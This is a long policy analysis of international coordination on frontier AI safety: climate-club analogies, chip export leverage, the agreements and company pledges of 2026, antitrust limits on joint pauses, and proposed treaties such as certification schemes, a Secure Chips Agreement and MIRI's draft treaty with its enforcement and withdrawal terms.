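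Supporters of penalties can fairly reply that these clubs changed little because they had no penalties, and so did not test Nordhaus's idea. The Montreal Protocol also suggests that trade restrictions can work. But more than ten years after Nordhaus published his proposal, no group of governments has adopted it. He may be right about what a club would achieve but too optimistic about whether governments would create one.

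A tariff on outsiders also does nothing about members that cheat. Harstad considers an agreement whose members stop cooperating once they catch one of them cheating. If countries value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, a member will comply only if it would have at least an 11% chance each year of being caught cheating. At 80%, the chance must be at least 25%. Mavroidis and Tarr propose adding rising tariffs on members that miss their interim targets.

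### Does the comparison carry over to AI?

Supplier countries can withhold AI chips more easily than a club can tax all trade, because a handful of governments could cut off a non-member, whereas customs officials in every member country would have to collect a general tariff. For a country that hopes to host large data centres, losing access to advanced chips would be much worse than paying a 4% tariff. Such a country would be in a similar position to India in 1992, especially if members also offered it chips or money for joining.

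But a chip ban costs suppliers revenue, so each has the same reason to defect that suppliers had in earlier embargoes. Nordhaus's tariff avoids this problem because it can earn money for the members that impose it.

Exclusion is a weaker threat against the leading AI powers. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle deny the United States lithography machines, processors and memory, but their companies depend on American technology and customers, and Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military support. China already lacks legal access to the best American chips, so a coalition could not threaten to take them away. It could instead reward China for joining by restoring access, but China could use the chips to race if it later left.

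The leaders would also give up more than most countries do under a modest carbon price. In the earlier example, a leader weighs an agreement worth 1 against a race. If victory is worth 2, racing is worth 1.2, so a penalty of just over 0.2 on outsiders would keep the leader in the agreement. If victory is worth 5, racing is worth 3, and the penalty would have to exceed 2, twice the value of the agreement. This resembles Nordhaus's $100 case, in which the obligation costs more than any plausible penalty.

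Montreal had another advantage that an AI agreement may lack. Companies could replace CFCs at a reasonable cost, and DuPont expected to profit from doing so. A company that gives up training a more capable model has no obvious substitute that would earn as much. Smaller or specialised models may be enough for many customers, and an agreement could encourage companies to develop safer methods, as Montreal did with refrigerants. But companies that had invested in ever larger models would still lose a lot, and customers would probably still want the capabilities those models would have had.

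Members would also find it harder to recognise prohibited products. Inspectors can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a model's answers do not show how much computing power its developer used to train it. A developer could also shuffle its products as steelmakers do, selling a compliant model to members while using a more dangerous one elsewhere.

Leakage could also do more damage to an AI agreement. A climate agreement keeps most of its benefit if 12% of the emissions cut leaks away, but if AI safety depends on the weakest link, a single dangerous training run in a non-member country could cause the catastrophe. Nordhaus did not model damage that becomes catastrophic beyond a threshold, and he notes that such damage would create different problems for treaty design. The leakage rate could also be higher, because computing jobs are cheaper to move than steelworks.

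Barrett now favours narrow agreements on particular industries or pollutants over a single treaty that covers everything. One example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs and had the backing of the American chemical industry. For AI, governments could begin with duties that place little burden on leading developers, such as protecting model weights from theft, and deny chips to countries that refuse. A chip ban would be much more likely to secure that kind of agreement than one that caps training.

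## What have governments and AI firms agreed so far, and who stays outside?

By December 2026 governments and AI companies had reached several agreements on AI safety, but none withheld chips or trade from those who stayed out. Only one is a treaty, and it barely covers frontier models. The table includes a French declaration from November because both states and companies signed it.

| Arrangement | Who is in | Who is out | What is binding | Cost of leaving |
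|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | European states and the EU; the United States, Canada and Japan have also signed | China | Human rights duties, for states that ratify | About three months' notice |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, South Korea | Nothing | Some embarrassment |
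| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Two governments | Everyone else | No published duty beyond talking | Loss of a source of warnings |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The US president, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI | All foreign developers | Nothing in law | Perhaps the president's displeasure |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | The United States, China, Google, Meta | Promises, with no shared risk limits | Some embarrassment |

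### The convention and the two Calls

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Signatories must ratify the convention before they are obliged to carry it out, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council.

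A party to the convention must make sure its public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For companies, it can choose between applying the convention's duties and taking other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt national security work, and leaves out most research on systems not yet in use. A party could therefore comply fully while a company on its territory trained a dangerous model.

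The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026. The text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call creates no agency, threshold or testing duty, so governments would still have to negotiate these.

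Most of the signatories gave up little, because they have few frontier developers and the new duties would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. But an accident in California or Beijing would harm them too. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation.

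France stayed out in September but hosted its own meeting on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting declaration, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and six smaller companies. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

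### The US-China channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that it respected the American wording.

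*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither the US nor China explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each would have to tell the other. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (The Tribune, 2026), an Indian opinion article, compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both sides then knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but there is no shared definition of an AI incident.

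Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel would have been busy in 2026 under Triolo's threshold, but might not have been used at all under Chan's. Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

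In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. But *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), an issue of the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, found little new in China's account of the meeting beyond a plan to write an "action plan" for relations in general. The American side had not yet published an account.

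Bessent announced the main result in a television interview the next day: the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign in advance. At the same summit, the United States, China and Russia promised in writing to hold talks on nuclear risks, so the US and Chinese governments could probably have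 written down the AI agreement if they had wanted to be held to it.

Either country can make the channel useless without withdrawing from it, by not answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The American rule on remote access to chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, came in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries currently allow.

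### What middle powers can and cannot do

The countries that want international verification have no authority over most frontier developers. The two governments with that authority have agreed only to talk. A warning channel can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not help Kenya or Germany find out whether a model is safe.

Middle powers, meaning countries with some economic weight but no leading frontier developer, control things that the leaders need. The times in the table are rough judgements.

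| What they control | Who holds it | Did they sign the Call for Control? | How soon withholding it would hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The EU, Japan, India, Britain | The European Commission did; the others did not | At once | No hold over models that a company uses only internally |
| Lithography machines | The Netherlands | Yes | Years, or sooner if servicing stops | Factories keep the machines they have |
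| Memory chips | South Korea | No | Months | An American supplier, Micron, could fill some orders |
| Chip-making equipment and materials | Japan | No | Months for materials, years for machines | American companies make some of the equipment |
| Sites for data centres | Singapore and the United Arab Emirates; Malaysia and Indonesia | The first two did; the others did not | At once for centres already running | The chips come from American companies |

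Memory is probably the strongest of these against the United States, because every new AI processor needs it. But if South Korea refused to supply American developers until the US government accepted inspections, it would lose sales in one of its most important industries and risk retaliation from a country that helps defend it. Carrying out the threat would hurt South Korea so much that the threat is hard to believe when the demand is a cap on training, and it would be out of proportion to a smaller demand, such as access to test results.

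Middle powers also lack a common position. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes two competing groups. Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative to secure AI supply chains, has 26 signatories. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, has 37 members, including Malaysia and Indonesia, where Chinese companies have rented restricted chips. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups and also signed the Call. Australia and Singapore signed a Pax Silica declaration in November and continued their AI contacts with Beijing days later.

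Belonging to several groups protects a country from being cut off by the United States or China, but it makes a joint threat harder to organise. Pax Silica's members also need materials from China, which refines an average of about 70% of the world's supply of each of 20 strategic minerals. If they tried to use chips as leverage against China, they would risk the kind of pressure the United States faced over rare earths.

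More modest aims look achievable. The Tribune urges India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the meanings between themselves. Middle powers could adopt a common incident form and require it of every developer that sells in their markets. The burden would be small, so few developers would leave over it, and American or Chinese officials deciding when to use the channel would have a definition to work from. Host countries could also make data centres report large training runs, though neither measure would limit what a developer trains at home.

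### The firms as a coalition

Companies also face a free-rider problem. Few firms lead the field, so each can see roughly what the others release, but a single competitor that stays outside an agreement can take a large part of the market.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. This promise did not depend on what competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

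An example shows why a company might want that condition. Suppose two developers, firm A and firm B, share a market that yields $1 billion in profit a month, and whichever has the better model takes 60% of it. Firm A is four months ahead, and both are considering a six-month pause.

| Who pauses | A's profit over six months | B's profit over six months | Who leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion | A, by four months |
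| A only | $3.2 billion | $2.8 billion | B, by two months |
| Both | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion | A, by four months |

By staying outside the pledge, B gains $400 million and takes the lead, which may be worth far more. B also keeps its plans private and can recruit researchers who dislike the pause. If both firms paused, A would lose nothing relative to B, but both would lose customers to a third firm that carried on.

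Anthropic's condition protects it from the case in the middle row of the table, but it would work poorly as an industry-wide rule. If every developer promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, at most one would ever have to pause, and none would when the race was close, which is when rivals are most tempted to race. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 had a similar clause, which let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both clauses allow less restraint when rivals are careless but don't require more when rivals are careful.

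#### The September pledges

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company that ignored it might still worry about the government's power over export licences and contracts, which the Commerce Department had demonstrated with its short-lived ban on Anthropic's Fable 5. The accord is therefore only as strict as the president wants it to be, and VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

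Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but is not reported to have made the same commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

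OpenAI's quick response suggests that a public pledge can draw in a rival when it requires little sacrifice. Evaluators might delay a release or leak a secret, but they do not stop a company from training its next model. Evaluators could also make a later joint pause more credible. Each company could promise to pause once all the others on a list had made the same promise, so that none would have to go first, much as the Council of Europe convention takes effect only after five ratifications. The companies would still need to know that the others had stopped, and an evaluator inside each one could confirm this without revealing its research plans.

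#### Competition law

A joint pause by AI companies may be illegal. American law treats many agreements between competitors to limit output as unlawful whatever their purpose, and EU law has a similar ban with limited exceptions. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a pause by saying that racing is unsafe.

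Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government accused the large car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. Leading AI companies could use a safety pact to protect their position, such as by agreeing on tests that only they could afford. Common testing standards that any developer can use are easier to defend than limits on output.

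Governments can remove most of this risk. A legislature can order the pause itself or exempt the agreement, and the US Justice Department can state in advance that it does not intend to sue. This gives Washington something close to a veto over joint restraint by the leading American companies. A company can still pause alone, but it then faces the situation described in the middle row of the table.

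### Kapelko's matchmaker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would need no government to enforce it. The scheme offers companies profitable deals with each other and uses part of the profit to pay for safety research, without making one company's restraint depend on another's.

The starting point is a race in which deploying a system costs I and a safe system is worth V to the market. The first company to deploy gets a share 1 − S of that value and the second gets S. The system is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, each company loses D. The expected payoffs are:

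- First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both companies suffer the loss D, so D does not affect whether a company prefers to be first or second. A company prefers to be first once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), but being first has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Suppose that I is 10, S is 0.2, π is 80% and D is 100. A company then wants to be first once V passes about 21, although deploying is worthwhile only if V is above about 47. If V is 30, being first has an expected payoff of −10.8 and being second −15.2. Each company therefore rushes to deploy a system that it expects to lose money on. Kapelko calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "Suicide Region".

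The matchmaker is meant to close it in four steps:

1. It finds two laboratories with complementary chips, data or methods and arranges for them to share.
2. It charges a fee for the deal. Sharing makes both laboratories faster and so brings deployment nearer, and the fee should equal the extra expected harm.
3. It spends the fees on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. This raises π.
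4. It excludes any laboratory that it catches arranging deals directly to avoid the fee.

In the example, the dangerous range disappears once π reaches about 97%. The threat of exclusion can be strong. If a deal brings each laboratory 10 and its half of the fee is 2, a laboratory that avoids the fee saves 2 once. If it is then excluded, it would lose future deals worth 72 after fees, assuming it expects one deal per period and values each period at 90% of the one before.

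But this scheme doesn't require any laboratory to slow down, and the deals speed up the race. The restraint of a developer with a large lead matters most, but that developer may gain little from sharing and so have the least reason to join. It could also use any published safety research without giving anything in return. To secure restraint, the matchmaker would have to offer deals only to laboratories that kept to an agreed pace. The scheme would then be a club like Nordhaus's, except that the penalty would be the loss of deals instead of a tariff.

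Kapelko also points out that some alignment research makes models more capable as well as safer. If such research exceeds a certain share of the total, the fund cannot win the race against capabilities, however many deals the matchmaker arranges. Even if all the research improves only safety, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed by only about 29% when little safety research was under way at the start. The scheme would also have to begin well before companies are close to deploying dangerous systems, and competition authorities might object to the largest developers pooling their chips and data.

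### Do partial agreements lead to wider ones?

Supporters of partial agreements can point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and, less than two months later, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The hotline probably did not cause the treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis had already alarmed both governments and test-ban talks had begun years earlier. But the case shows that rivals can make a small agreement without using it as an excuse to avoid a larger one.

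In AI, some commitments have followed earlier ones. Several companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before California made this a legal duty for large developers in 2025. Five of the six countries in the Paris Call had already signed the Call for Control, and France was the sixth. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement in November could lay a foundation for later cooperation.

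Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws against hacking now, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. This would require no new treaty, but the American government would have to prosecute its own leading companies, and European courts would have to accept that the EU's AI Act covers accidents during development.

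Partial agreements can also serve as a reason to refuse stricter ones. Trump signed the accord with the six companies eight days after the Call for Control. A government that prefers self-policing can now answer demands for outside verification by pointing to the companies' own auditors. The Tribune warns that the US-China dialogue could let the two countries set rules for everyone else, but so far the greater danger seems to be that they won't set any. Between September and the end of November, they produced a channel without a published threshold and an unwritten promise about military AI.

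The companies' record is more mixed. They have accepted outside evaluators and auditors, which they had less reason to do a few years ago, but Anthropic weakened the pledge that would have required it to give up the most. If the evaluators get real access and can publish what they find, a later agreement could use them as inspectors. If the companies choose the evaluators and control their reports, governments will have to build their own inspection capacity from scratch.

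## How do proposed AI treaties deal with countries that do not join?

Three proposals would penalise countries that stay out of an AI agreement. One would close members' markets to AI from countries that regulate it badly, another would deny those countries advanced chips, and the strictest would also authorise sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had written the agreed standards into law and could enforce them. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a country could fail certification because its rules were too lax or because it did not apply them.

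The model is civil aviation, where the UN's aviation agency audits each country's safety oversight but cannot punish anyone. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of the UN agency's standards, and China and the EU have related policies. A country that wants its airlines to fly to those markets therefore has a strong reason to comply.

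Certified countries would license frontier AI models (those above 10^24 FLOP, for example), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer. Members could then refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.

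In a stronger version, a country would have to write both trade rules into its own law to get a certificate. Members would then punish outsiders by default, and a government that wanted to exempt one would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow until the agreement weakened or collapsed.

They also argue that the trade rules would fit World Trade Organization law, which has exceptions for safety and national security. Members would probably have to show that no milder measure would work. The rules look easier to defend than Nordhaus's tariff on everything an outsider sells, because they apply to the product that causes the concern.

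Similar schemes have changed national laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% to 76%. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

Some countries would stay out only because they could not afford a regulator, and the new organisation could monitor companies on their behalf. In aviation, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train officials after a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in its oversight. This kind of help does nothing about a country that stays out because it wants to attract laboratories.

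### Chips in exchange for safeguards

In 2025 Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield's agreement would let a country import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified that country's regulation of frontier AI.

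Trager and colleagues start with access to markets and add chip controls, whereas Belfield makes access to chips the main incentive to join. Belfield's approach is simpler to enforce because customs officials can follow a shipment of chips more easily than they can find out which AI model a foreign supplier used to design a car part.

The agreement would also give importers a clearer test than current American policy does. Malaysia and Brazil, which now depend on American licences, could secure a supply of chips by regulating their own data centres well. The United States would have to give up some discretion over exports, and it may not want to send its best chips to China on the basis of a certificate. If it refused, the agreement would offer China very little.

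### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, November 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until developers can pursue it safely, which might take decades. Its limits depend on the computing power used for training. The table's last column uses MIRI's assumptions that chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their top speed.

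| Training run | Rule | Time to reach the upper or stated limit on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | About a week |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Two years |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned | About ten weeks |

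The ban's training limit is well below the amount of compute used for recent models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. The ban would still allow developers to run those models. MIRI chose a low limit because algorithms keep improving and nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

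Each member would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work, and members would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

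#### What outsiders lose

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. They would also need permission from the treaty's technical body to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology. These include the main processors in modern phones and laptops, so the treaty could do far more damage to a non-member's economy than current export controls do.

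Non-parties could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would see how the chips were used. MIRI mentions a ban on these rentals as a possible further step. The November 2026 American rule does almost the opposite of allowing monitored rentals, because it restricts Chinese rentals abroad.

MIRI's draft treaty would give members access to supervised chips. MIRI also wants richer members to share costs and give technical help, and it wants a ban on imports of AI services from non-parties, but the draft's articles do not include the ban.

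#### Duties that follow people abroad

Members would promise not to assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting or teaching it, or by supplying its tools. MIRI gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Any of those countries that had joined would have to stop its part of the work.

MIRI describes these duties as applying to people and organisations wherever they go, so a researcher who moved to a country outside the treaty could still risk arrest. But the draft article imposes the duty only on states, so each member would need a law covering its citizens' work abroad, like the American licensing rule for people who support chip production in China. Such a law might not cover a researcher who had become a citizen of the host country.

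MIRI estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. The treaty's officials could interview people who have worked on restricted research and monitor where they work. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to take safer jobs. An international centre founded in 1994 did something similar for Soviet nuclear scientists to keep them from selling their skills.

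#### Escalation and withdrawal

If a country or company seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or if there was no time for them, a member could take "protective actions", such as sabotaging the project through cyberattacks, seizing chips or destroying a data centre. The member would need credible evidence and would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

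A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment under supervision. It would still face protective actions if it later tried to develop superintelligence. MIRI found little precedent for such strict exit terms.

These terms would make it harder for a country to join, import chips and then leave with them. The United States and China are less likely to comply, since a superpower that had decided to race would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres first. The terms therefore mostly restrain countries that those two could already pressure in other ways.

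Taiwan makes almost all AI processors, but it might be unable to sign a treaty because most governments do not recognise it as a state. MIRI suggests copying an arrangement from nuclear policy. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the UN's nuclear agency.

### A laboratory gets an invitation

Suppose the United States and most other rich countries have joined one of these agreements, but a mid-sized country with cheap hydropower has not. It invites a leading American laboratory to move there and train a model that no member would allow. The laboratory wants a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips.

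The laboratory would gain much more from the freedom to train than from cheaper power, which would not justify the move on its own. The data centre might draw 140 megawatts. If the host charged 3 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8, the laboratory would save about $60 million a year, roughly 2% of the $3 billion that the chips would cost at MIRI's 2025 price.

| Step | Certification | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft |
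|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory sets up a company in the host country | No obstacle | No obstacle | The home government must prevent it from supporting prohibited research |
| Its researchers move | No obstacle | No obstacle | The home government can punish them if its law covers work abroad |
| It copies its code and weights | The home government can refuse to allow the export | Depends on the home government's own rules | The home government must stop prohibited methods from leaving, but the rule is less clear for finished models |
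| It buys 100,000 chips | Members refuse, if they have adopted the export rule | Members refuse | Members refuse |
| It rents chips in a member country | Licensed data centres turn it away | Depends on that country's own rules | Inspectors block any run above 10^24 FLOP |
| It trains on chips already in the host country | No obstacle | No obstacle | Members impose sanctions and may attack |
| It sells the model to members' customers | Members refuse, if they have adopted the import rule | No obstacle | No obstacle, unless members add an import ban |

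All three designs can stop the laboratory from buying chips, which would be the hardest obstacle for it to work around. With 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about four months under MIRI's assumptions. If the laboratory had to rely on 5,000 H100s already in the host country, the same run would take more than six years. It would probably give up the plan or try to buy smuggled chips.

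But the same 5,000 chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. Refusing to sell chips can keep the host from training a frontier model, but it cannot enforce a limit as low as MIRI's. MIRI expects outsiders' chips to break down or become obsolete, which would take years. Until then, members would have to threaten an attack over the kind of training run that dozens of developers had carried out legally by 2025, and the host might reasonably doubt the threat.

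The import rule would deter a laboratory that earns most of its revenue in member countries, but not one that wanted the model for its own research. The host country could also make the laboratory part of its intelligence service. The project would then fall outside the certification scheme's standards, which cover only civilian AI, although members could still refuse to supply chips.

The proposed import rule depends on where developers trained the AI used in a product, so a carmaker in the host country could use a model trained in a certified country and keep selling to members. The host's other exporters would therefore suffer less than airlines do in a country that fails an aviation audit. The host could keep the laboratory without risking most of its trade, unless members also penalised goods unrelated to the laboratory.

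The host might instead join the agreement, import the chips legally and then give notice of withdrawal. Under certification or the Secure Chips Agreement, it would lose its certificate and receive no more shipments, but it would keep the chips it already had. The MIRI draft would require it to give them up within a year. But if it expelled the inspectors on the first day, it could finish the four-month run well before that deadline. The members would have to act within weeks for the withdrawal terms to matter.

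### What if Washington or Beijing cheats?

In the MIRI draft, the United States and China control enforcement through the treaty's Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The council has to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty.

Each government would have other ways to detect the other's violations. Inspectors would already be at declared sites, the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Each government would also use its own satellites and spies. But a government that found a violation could do little through the council, and its strongest response would be to resume its own development.

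MIRI suggests several stronger measures but leaves them out of the draft. Each side could install switches that let it disable the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments regularly approved them. Members could also put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. These measures would make a sudden exit less useful. But they would also give each government power over infrastructure that the other's economy and perhaps its military relied on, which would make the agreement much harder to sign.

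Certification has a similar weakness. If the United States stopped enforcing the standards, the other members would have to refuse American AI and withhold equipment from American companies. Few could keep that up for long, so they would be more likely to lower the standards or pretend the United States still met them.

### Would members attack a nuclear power?

The precedents that MIRI's draft cites for protective actions are actions against countries without nuclear weapons. They include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, it received sanctions but kept its weapons.

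MIRI replies that governments would accept more risk if they understood that superintelligence could kill everyone. An explicit threat could also deter a project before it started, and sabotage is less provocative than an air strike. MIRI's argument is plausible if governments share its view of the danger and have good evidence about the project. A leader who thinks the risk is 1% would be much less willing to attack Russia over a data centre.

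The legal basis for acting against non-parties is also weaker than MIRI's draft suggests. MIRI appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes a right to respond to an armed attack, and many lawyers would not accept that training a model qualifies. Members can promise not to retaliate against each other for protective actions, but a non-party has made no such promise.

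Treaty members could probably use only chip controls, sanctions and covert sabotage against a nuclear-armed country that had not joined. These might be enough against a country without its own advanced chip industry. In the relocation example, a nuclear-armed host would still struggle to get 100,000 chips, but it could use the ones it had without much fear of an air strike.

### Does refusing chips create rival suppliers?

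A country that cannot buy chips has a reason to make them, and Huawei's research into lithography is an example. An agreement led only by the United States and its allies would give China even more reason to continue. China could then sell chips to countries that had failed certification, which would make both certification and Belfield's agreement much less effective.

This objection is weaker against the MIRI draft, as long as China remains a member and does not supply outsiders. Members would also stop research on better AI chips. Even transfers of chip-making equipment between members would need the council's consensus, to keep a country from building a chip factory and then leaving the treaty.

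Certification could reduce the problem by letting China qualify for chips if it met the standards. Chinese companies would then have less reason to pay for inferior substitutes. But Washington has changed its chip policy several times, so Beijing would probably keep funding domestic suppliers in case the policy changed again.

### Would outsiders see a cartel?

Excluded states could reasonably call the MIRI draft a cartel. Its council could amend the treaty by consensus among its own members, without the agreement of other signatories. American and Chinese inspectors would decide which medium-sized training runs could go ahead in Brazil or Kenya, and the technical body would give the American and Chinese governments all the information it received. Other countries could join discussions only if the council chose them.

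Existing models would make the inequality worse, because American and Chinese companies could keep running models trained far above the limit, while a newcomer could not train a competing one. The leaders would stop advancing, but they might keep their commercial advantage for decades.

MIRI replies that the two leading countries would also carry the largest burdens. They would give up the race they are most likely to win, and council members would fund the treaty's regular budget. The council could add other powerful states later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats countries unequally, yet it has 191 parties. However, its nuclear powers at least promised to work towards disarmament, and many other parties complain that they have not done so.

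Trager and colleagues offer other countries more influence. The board of their organisation would include countries with and without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society groups. It could reserve some seats for whichever countries were most advanced in AI at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, so a country that built up its own AI industry could gain a seat. Any country could also get a certificate by meeting published standards. Excluding a country for failing to meet them would be easier to justify than excluding it by an American or Chinese veto.

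Fairer rules would also help with enforcement, because a country that sees the agreement as a cartel will be more willing to host a laboratory evading the rules and less willing to report one in a neighbouring country. But the leading AI countries may refuse to join if they have too little control, and without them the members would have no chips to withhold from countries that stay out.

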